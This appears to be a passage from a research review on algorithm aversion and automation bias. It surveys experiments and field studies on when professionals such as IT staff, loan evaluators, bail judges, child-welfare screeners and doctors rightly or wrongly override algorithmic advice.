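| | Outcome offered by algorithm | Outcome offered by human | Control offered by algorithm | Control offered by human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 25.5% | 20.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Real investment of £1 | 24.8% | 21.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Imagined dating service | 10.1% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 13.3% |

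In the experiment with real money, control had no statistically significant effect. In dating, control mattered more than accuracy, and participants also slightly preferred the human expert.

The money and dating experiments are hard to compare because the better investment promised seven times the return of the worse one, while the better dating service was only 20 points more accurate. Control might have mattered more in the investment experiments if the returns had been closer, and people may also care little about controlling £1.

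These experiments show that people will give up control for a sufficiently better result, at least in some decisions. They provide little evidence about algoactivism, because the participants were choosing someone to decide for them, whereas a radiologist who accepts an AI system's advice gives up a judgment they have trained for years to make.

### Quiz teams with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues recruited 23 competitive quiz players, who formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On "bonus" questions, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

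The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. The questions were designed to suit different human and AI strengths, which made such a large gain possible. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available.

When a team was wrong and an AI system had the right answer, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When a team was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. The first error was therefore more common, but both rates are low, and they describe different sets of questions. They also hide a much larger difference between answers that teams felt sure of and answers they did not:

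| | Missed a correct AI answer | Gave up a correct answer for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in first answer | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Unsure of first answer | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| All | 3.9% | 1.7% |

The same players under-relied on AI when they felt sure and over-relied on it when they did not, although the 8.8% figure is based on few cases. The overall rate of missed opportunities is low partly because teams often had only a weak answer of their own to defend, or none at all.

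In the rare cases where one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams missed the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes. But an AI system's agreement is also a real, if fallible, reason to keep an answer, so some of these teams may have been unlucky rather than stubborn.

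In a different part of the game, teams more often made the opposite error of trusting an AI teammate for too long. On "tossup" questions, AI teammates could answer without asking anyone, and teams could mute them for the rest of the game if they were losing points. In hindsight, 73% of the muting decisions came too late and 18% came too early, although the early ones were off by a wider margin.

Skill at the quiz did not predict skill at using AI. One strong team rejected too much help and one weak team accepted too much, which fits the usual account, but nine teams are too few to establish a pattern.

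### When discounting makes sense

Discounting advice is a mistake only if the advice deserves more weight than it gets. Suppose that a person's errors are independent of the adviser's, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The best weight on advice is then

s² / (s² + t²)

where s is the typical size of the person's own errors and t is the typical size of the adviser's. Two equally accurate people should therefore move halfway toward each other. Someone whose errors are half as large as the adviser's should move only 20% of the way.

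By this rule, a weight of 0.3 is right for someone whose errors are about two thirds as large as the adviser's. The security professionals do not seem to have been that much more accurate than the tournament's forecasters, since they did no better than the public even when the advice was labeled as human. A leading specialist may well be that much more accurate than a mediocre system.

It is also reasonable to be cautious about advice from an unknown source. The security professionals were told only that some of the advice came from "an algorithm", not how accurate it had been. Still, knowing the accuracy may not change how people use advice very much. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how accurate the AI was, and both groups revised their estimates similarly.

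Having relevant information that the advice leaves out is another good reason to depart from it. A baseball fan who remembers who won the award in 1975 should ignore the rule for that year. The knowledgeable fans still did worse overall, so they must also have ignored the rule in many years when they did not know the winner.

### From forecasting games to professional work

Whether these results apply to professionals depends partly on how they acquired their expertise. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback and rarely transfers from one field to another. In a 1987 study by Keren, cited by Sieck and Arkes, expert bridge players estimated their chances very accurately, while less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge players learn within minutes whether they judged a hand correctly, but national security forecasters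 may wait years for an answer, and some of their questions never get a clear one.

In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, a bias they shared with the general public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments, so their overconfidence is not simply a fixed trait of experts.

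Studies of other professions also provide some direct evidence of discounting. Experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts, according to a 2011 study that Logg and colleagues cite. In a 1996 study by Whitecotton, professional financial analysts who felt more confident before forecasting earnings relied less on a decision aid. Radiologists in a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, which Kovach and colleagues describe as "automation neglect".

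Other evidence from professionals contradicts the idea that experts discount advice more than novices do. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists rejected correct suggestions about as often as inexperienced ones, and in the lung trial, junior pathologists rejected more correct advice than senior ones. Overconfidence may explain why people reject good advice but not any difference between experts and novices.

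Professionals can neglect a useful aid almost entirely. Sieck and Arkes describe an accurate formula for identifying heart disease, designed to reduce unnecessary admissions to coronary care units. Doctors in one emergency room had to use it during a trial, but when it became optional, they used it for only 2.8% of patients. Overconfidence might explain this, but so might the time it took to check the formula, a sense that diagnosis was the doctors' own job, or the fear of being blamed for wrongly sending a patient home.

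## Trials in workplaces

Professionals have more to lose from a mistake than players of a forecasting game, because they may have to answer for it. *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large Indian technology company, where 154 IT support staff volunteered to test a new tool. The tool helped only those with moderate experience.

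### An IT help desk

Employees who need a password reset or cannot log in send the IT department a "help ticket". The company has more than 7,000 "runbooks", step-by-step instructions for fixing particular problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. The machine learning tool compared the text of each ticket with the runbooks and listed the closest matches. The employee handling the ticket picked one and checked details such as the server address, and the tool carried out the steps automatically. An employee who liked none of the matches could "release" the ticket for someone to resolve by hand later, which counted as a failure in the experiment.

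After an hour of training, each person had four hours to resolve four tickets by hand and, in most cases, slightly changed versions of the same four using the tool. The company randomized which method came first. The tool's top recommendation was right for 90.2% of tickets, but nobody told the staff how accurate it was.

Overall, the tool made almost no difference. Staff resolved 70.3% of tickets with it and 68.0% by hand. Their responses to its top recommendation were as follows:

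| | Recommendation correct | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | 76.0% | 6.2% |
| **Rejected** | 14.2% | 3.6% |

Staff chose the right runbook for 79.6% of tickets, about 11 points below what they would have achieved by always taking the top recommendation. Even with the right runbook, they failed to resolve some tickets because they left a detail wrong. Four fifths of their overrides rejected correct advice, mostly by releasing the ticket. But staff rejected 37% of wrong recommendations and only 16% of correct ones, so they could tell them apart better than the used-car buyers could.

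The small average difference hides large differences between experience groups. The table shows how many percentage points more or fewer tickets each group resolved with the tool than by hand, after statistical adjustment:

| Years of IT experience | Staff | All tickets | First-time tickets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 45 | −21.2 | −29.4 |
| 4 to 6 | 44 | +16.2 | −0.6 |
| 7 to 9 | 26 | +19.8 | +21.1 |
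| 10 or more | 38 | −5.1 | +4.8 |

Across all tickets, the two middle groups did significantly better with the tool and the least experienced did significantly worse. The small loss among the most experienced could easily be due to chance.

The last column leaves out tickets that a person had already seen in the other format, in case practice had made them easier. Allen and Choudhury treat this check as confirming their result, but the gain among staff with four to six years of experience disappears, possibly because the check uses only about half the data. Even so, the only gain that appears in both columns comes from 26 people.

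### Ability and aversion

Allen and Choudhury had predicted that moderate experience would be best. In their model, experience improves people's ability to judge advice, but at a declining rate, since a second year on the job teaches more than a twelfth. Experience also makes people more averse to advice, for reasons that laboratory studies suggest, such as overconfidence. In simplified form:

benefit from the tool = ability − aversion

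Another year of experience increases the benefit as long as it adds more ability than aversion, and reduces the benefit after that. A graph of the benefit against experience therefore looks like an upside-down U.

Allen and Choudhury compared each person's results with and without the tool. The estimated benefit changed with years of experience, x, according to 0.085x − 0.006x², rising by roughly 30 percentage points over the first seven years and then falling. A separate test that did not assume a curve found the same pattern.

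The model can accommodate very different results, which makes it hard to refute. If aversion is weak in an occupation, experts will gain most from AI advice, and if it is strong, they will gain least. Allen and Choudhury expect aversion to outweigh ability sooner where experience teaches people little, as in geopolitical forecasting, and to matter less where people can see how an algorithm works or have some control over it. However, the model doesn't specify how strong aversion will be in a particular job. Allen and Choudhury also did not expect, based on the model, that beginners would do worse with the tool than without it.

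The company could not randomly assign experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their tickets also differed, because each of the company's three grades of support staff had its own pool, with harder problems for senior staff. This difference matters less because the main analysis compares each person's results with and without the tool, mostly on the same tickets. The tool was also about equally accurate in all three pools, and the inverted U appeared even within the middle grade.

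Even the "most experienced" staff were fairly young, as all the participants were between 23 and 35 and none had more than 15 years of experience. The experiment can't show how someone with 30 years in the job would respond, or whether any of the groups would have changed their behavior after using the tool for a month.

### Why staff rejected correct advice

Both the least and the most experienced staff often released tickets for which the tool had recommended the right runbook. Allen and Choudhury argue that the two groups did so for different reasons. This part of their analysis is exploratory, because it compares groups of people rather than each person's results with and without the tool.

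The least experienced staff released the harder tickets. Colleagues of the same grade took about nine minutes longer to resolve the released tickets than the ones the beginners attempted. In interviews, junior staff said they did not know enough to judge the recommendation and would rather leave a ticket for someone to resolve by hand than run the wrong runbook and have to repair the result.

This is nearly the opposite of the usual account of novices. People in the film experiments readily accepted AI answers, but a wrong one cost them 10 cents at most. Beginners may be more willing to accept advice they can't check when little is at stake.

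*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) proposes another reason why less skilled workers might reject good advice. In Weitzner's mathematical model, skilled workers sometimes know better than the algorithm and should override it, so overriding looks like a sign of skill. Less skilled workers then override good advice to protect their reputations. This doesn't fit the help desk very well, because releasing a difficult ticket is unlikely to make a worker look skilled. It may apply better to forecasters or analysts, who can replace the algorithm's answer with their own.

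The most experienced staff released tickets no harder than the ones they attempted, so difficulty does not seem to be why they released them. When people attempted tickets with the tool, success tended to rise with experience, though the trend fell just short of statistical significance. Senior staff could apparently use the tool well when they chose to.

In interviews, they said they were cautious because they believed they understood how the company's systems depended on one another better than the tool did, and because they felt responsible for any damage. The tool described its solution with only a short label, such as "Start AWS Cluster", which did not give them enough information to rule out side effects. One senior employee worried that a runbook might bring down a key server, and added that "an inexperienced employee will never think like that."

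Their caution may have been more reasonable than the results suggest. If someone rejects a correct recommendation, they might spend half an hour searching for the runbook. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, that risk is worth taking when following a wrong one would create more than four and a half hours of extra work. Crashing a key server could easily do that, though most wrong runbooks would presumably do less harm. The experiment measured only how many tickets people resolved, so its results didn't include the benefit of avoiding a crash.

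Senior staff may also have released the tickets where a failure would have done the most damage. Allen and Choudhury could not have detected this because they measured how long tickets took to resolve, not how risky they were. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether senior staff distrusted the recommendation or the software that would carry it out.

Accountability can therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. It reduced automation bias in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, but at the help desk it seems to have led senior staff to reject correct advice.

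There is little sign of algoactivism here. Tickets took up only about a quarter of the working day, and staff considered them menial and told interviewers they welcomed a tool that would take over some of the work. Staff had volunteered, with strong encouragement from managers, so the sample may have included few people who resented the tool. But the results show that experienced workers can reject much correct advice even when they are not trying to defend their jobs or status.

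### Loan evaluators and algorithms that contradict themselves

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports a field experiment on loan applications in which overrides had better results. The experiment used a human-first workflow and varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, which is uncommon in the meta-analyses.

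Evaluators were more likely to override the algorithm when it contradicted itself, and these overrides were more likely to be right. For example, if an algorithm recommends refusing a loan but highlights the applicant's steady income and clean repayment record, an evaluator can see that something is wrong without knowing whether the applicant will repay. Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results.

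In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu said that the algorithm was highly accurate and usually worth following. The improvement came from a few well-chosen corrections, while disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The corrections mainly helped good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

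Lu said that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. This suggests that the reasons helped evaluators tell good advice from bad, rather than changing how readily they followed it. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's page of research summaries, the reasons improved results when evaluators had rich information but worsened them when information was limited. Evaluators with limited information may have had too little to check the reasons against.

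A companion study by Lu and Zhang (2025), *1 + 1 > 2?*, conducted with a large Asian microloan company, found a similar pattern. Evaluators saw either 12 pieces of information about an applicant, such as income and payment history, or about 60 more, including shopping habits and phone use. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Default rate |
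|---|---|
| People, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with rich information | 10.6% |
| AI alone with rich information | 5.2% |
| People and AI with rich information and explanations | 3.1% |

For every 1,000 loans, people working with the AI would have had 31 defaults, compared with 52 for the AI alone. But they did better than the AI only when they had both rich information and explanations, and either one alone added nothing. A low default rate doesn't prove that the decisions were good, because a lender can reduce defaults by approving only the safest applicants. *The Power of Disagreement* provides stronger evidence about the quality of decisions because it also measured whether evaluators approved the right people.

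The explanations also showed that the AI relied heavily on applicants' online gaming. Gaming is more common among men, so this introduced a gender bias into the AI's decisions. Evaluators who saw the explanations tended to reduce the bias when they reconsidered.

People can also add information that the algorithm never receives. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender's records. Loan officers added more to the profits from AI recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information, which is hard to express in numbers, such as an impression of an owner's character. They added less when they were mentally tired, averse to algorithms or had interests that conflicted with the lender's. These associations are weaker evidence of cause and effect than results from a randomized trial.

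### What overrides cost retailers

Several trials in retail directly measured the cost of professionals' overrides but did not compare novices with experts. In an early example, Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants at an automobile parts retailer could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

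Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that the tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, while merchants may have heard about demand from other sources. For an older product, the tool has years of sales data and the merchant probably has less to add.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two much larger trials at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country, and managers who specialize in a type of clothing can override it with a lower price. Unlike ordinary advice, the algorithm's price takes effect unless someone intervenes. Overrides applied to about 7% of daily prices, but sales at those prices accounted for about 15% of revenue.

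For the first trial, the researchers predicted how each proposed override would change the profit margin. They selected the half with the worst predicted effects, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and randomly blocked some of them for 15 days without telling the managers who had proposed them. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because profit with the overrides was low, and one half of the sample would have made a loss.

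The second trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and this time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products that managers had repriced, blocking overrides raised prices by about 14% and cut revenue by 38%, but had no significant effect on profit. The average effect on profit again combined different results. Blocking the overrides with better predictions reduced profit, while blocking those with worse predictions seemed to increase it, though not by a statistically significant amount.

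Managers' knowledge therefore had value, but they often used it crudely, setting the same discount in every country while the algorithm set a different one for each. A manager may notice that a style of boot is going out of fashion before the trend appears in the sales data and still choose the wrong price for most markets. Both trials lasted only about two weeks, too short to show what happened to clothes left unsold at the higher prices.

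Overrides can also reveal problems with the algorithm's instructions. Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company, receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Sometimes the workers had information that gave them a better solution than the algorithm's, and sometimes they were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions precisely.

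Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm instead of pressing workers to comply. The new version predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized trial, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, compared with 29.5% under the original algorithm, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

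### Buyers, delivery riders, bankers and admissions officers

AI advice can also change how hard professionals work. Lu's page summarizes an unpublished field experiment with buyers at a Chinese environmental technology firm. Buyers who saw AI recommendations put in less effort and relied on the AI too much, which increased costs. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder because they felt that they were competing with the AI and that their managers were monitoring them.

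Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this kind of problem with a formal model. The better an AI system is, the less people gain from staying alert, so they may leave more of the work to it. People could then do worse with a very good system than with a weaker one that keeps them alert. The model concerns incentives, which affect experts and novices alike.

Experienced workers can also become more willing to follow advice. In another unpublished study on Lu's page, experienced food-delivery riders followed an algorithm's suggestions more after the platform had improved it using human knowledge. They made more deliveries per hour. They were late more often at first, but their punctuality later recovered. The platform did not randomly assign riders to the change, so other developments may have contributed.

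Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied investment advice at a large European savings bank. They found that giving a banker the final say did not lower the quality of the AI's advice. The bankers may have changed little, or their good and bad changes may have balanced out.

Equally accurate models can give the same college applicant different scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found in a randomized field experiment that these arbitrary differences had little effect on admissions officers' decisions. Officers were right to disregard the differences, but those who did so by ignoring the scores would also have missed any useful information in them.

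## Records of overrides in courts, hiring, child welfare and clinics

Few organizations would let researchers randomly block decisions about jail or child protection, as Zalando did with discounts. Researchers mostly study such decisions using records that courts, employers and hospitals already keep. These records cover thousands of cases that professionals decided in their ordinary work, with consequences for the people concerned.

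These records often lack the outcome, which is their main weakness. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but the judge orders detention. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date or commit a crime on the street, so nobody learns whether the algorithm was right. If the judge had instead released someone the algorithm wanted to detain, the court would soon find out how that person behaved. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, as do banks with borrowers they refuse.

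### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. The judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

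Court records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without some way to estimate this, we can learn almost nothing from the records about how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share could be as high as 98% if none of these defendants would have misbehaved, because the algorithm would have released some of them safely, or as low as 0% if all of them would have misbehaved.

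The solution relies on the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants. The method has three steps:

1. **Estimate misconduct among everyone the algorithm would release.** Take the 84.5% of defendants for whom it recommended release. Some judges released nearly all of them and others released fewer. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. The line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%.
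2. **Repeat this for stricter and looser cutoffs.** This shows what misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
3. **Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.** A judge who released 84.5% of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 17% would have done about three points worse than the algorithm. Comparing at equal release rates means that a judge doesn't look unskilled just for being lenient.

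Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better, after correcting for chance because some judges had few cases. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide.

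The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. These figures imply, as a rough estimate, that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 132 cases per 1,000 defendants to 147, because more people would have been free.

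The method assumes that the line continues straight to 100%. This is fairly safe here, because many judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, so the line doesn't have to extend far. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the least favorable assumption about the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

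Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest. Years of experience, a law degree, a past career as a prosecutor and political affiliation made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. No other background characteristic had a significant effect, and with so many comparisons among 62 judges, this one could be a coincidence.

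The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the weaker ones, and responded in much the same way to the facts it used, such as a defendant's criminal record. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though both facts are weak predictors of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often used conditions such as addiction treatment.

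The weaker judges also reacted more to alarming but irrelevant cases. In the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges lowered their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, defendants' misconduct did not detectably fall after such a case, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

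These results don't fit either part of the usual account well. Experience did not make judges worse at overriding, and the better judges were better at distinguishing between defendants, not more willing to follow advice. But the setting may have made good overrides unusually hard. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned the defendant might learn something that wasn't in the algorithm's data.

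Judges may also follow or reject a recommendation because of how the decision will look. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision, plausibly because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime.

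In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates among defendants changed little, so public scrutiny did not make judges use the advice better.

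### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

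After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within about three months, after several weeks of paid training. The gain was smaller at locations where managers made more exceptions. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time.

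Hoffman and colleagues could not observe how rejected applicants would have performed, but some applicants whom managers first passed over were hired a month or more later. If the managers had seen something the test missed, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. Instead, green and yellow applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red applicant. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

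Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, at least among the roughly one quarter of workers whose output per hour the firms recorded. So these managers do not appear to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers.

A more serious weakness is that the records omit job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who hired a yellow one would seem to have ignored the test. The pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. The managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The study did not compare experienced managers with beginners.

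### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them an algorithm that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be reported again or removed from home. The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted the algorithm's input data, often by putting zeros in place of a family's history, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

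De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. After the workers began using the algorithm, their decisions moved closer to its scores, but they did not follow it blindly. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

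The investigations also suggest that these decisions were sensible. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others in the same range.

The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The algorithm flagged the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Workers dismissed 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those flagged by mistake because of the fault, so they still investigated most of the mistaken ones.

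The evidence is limited. The corrected score is itself a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it wasn't necessarily right. Whether a case was opened is closer to a real outcome, but that is a social worker's judgment and is recorded only for reports that the hotline investigated. Most of the faulty scores were also only slightly off.

### Why the studies point in different directions

Much of the contrast comes from the kind of error each tool made. Because of the fault in Allegheny County, the algorithm lacked facts that workers could still look up in the county's database. A worker who saw a long history of referrals beside a low score was in much the same position as Meehl's acquaintance who knew about the broken leg. The bail algorithm and the hiring test were working as intended. Most of their errors arose because human behavior is hard to predict, and a judge or manager can correct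 such errors only with information that actually predicts it.

The studies also differ in what they tested. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether hotline workers responded differently to faulty and correct scores. Angelova and colleagues tested whether bail judges achieved better results than the algorithm would have. The hotline workers could have caught many faulty scores and still done no better than the algorithm, if they also rejected many good ones. Nobody knows how the judges would have responded to a score based on missing data.

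Working conditions also differed. Hotline workers heard the caller's account and could consult hundreds of data items, while the judges had a short report. De-Arteaga and colleagues also stress that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the algorithm existed, and ask whether people hired afterwards would have noticed the same faults.

Professionals can therefore protect people from a malfunctioning system and still make decisions worse when the system works. The value of their discretion depends partly on how often and how badly the system malfunctions.

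### Goals that the algorithm does not score

An override can lower measured accuracy and still be right if the person is pursuing a legitimate goal that the algorithm doesn't account for. Allegheny County did not expect workers to follow the score every time, because they had to consider more than risk. Suppose a family has a score of 19, but a social worker finished investigating them last week and the new call repeats the same allegation. A hotline worker might reasonably send the next available investigator to another family. If the county later removes the child from home, the override will count as a failure to heed a high score, even if another visit would have revealed nothing new.

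When sentencing, judges may consider several goals, while an algorithm may predict only reoffending. A judge who gives a short sentence for a minor offense despite a high risk score may be applying the law correctly.

This defense is weaker for the bail judges, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still tested whether the judges had other goals. The results were similar when they counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. About a third of judges had smaller racial disparities in release than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. A goal the algorithm doesn't score can justify an override, but someone who appeals to one should be able to name it and show that the overrides serve it.

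### Drug alerts

Hospitals have some of the longest records of overrides, because prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations. Many of these warnings come from fixed rules, not machine learning, but doctors face the same choice of whether to accept them. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note that many studies have found frequent overrides. Reviewers can read the patient's chart afterwards and judge whether an override was justified, which partly makes up for missing outcomes.

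*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. The results were very different:

| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
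|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 60% of 24,849 | 68.2% of 496 |
| Kidney function | 78.2% of 4,120 | 29.4% of 289 |

Reviewers judged most overrides of interaction alerts justified and most overrides of kidney alerts mistaken. This suggests that doctors were much more careless about kidney alerts, whereas the override rate alone would suggest they were only somewhat more careless. Some of the mistaken overrides of interaction alerts exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage.

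Neither sample represents all doctors. The 496 interaction overrides came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers called an override "appropriate" if they found a good reason for it in the chart, but the patient may still have been harmed.

Doctors are right to override many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs with frequently overridden alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed the 28 relevant ones. A high override rate can be a reasonable response to a poor warning system and still be dangerous, as with Parasuraman and Riley's false alarms.

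Frequent exposure to alerts may lead prescribers to override more of them. Forty of the 584 prescribers who received kidney alerts triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs, while the others overrode 70% on average. The forty may have grown tired of the alerts, or they may have treated more patients with kidney disease and already weighed the risk.

### Does using AI erode skill?

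People can correct an AI system's errors only while they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors lose this ability. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. After that, the system was on or off depending on the date of the procedure. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

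Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. Bengio and colleagues report this result as a 6% drop, but it was a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the doctors' earlier detection rate.

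The clinics did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (counting those done with and without AI), so the doctors may have been overworked. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male, though the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per patient did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling and treated this one as an early signal.

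A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. "Experienced" here meant more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

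| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after the period with AI differed significantly from its results before, once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients.

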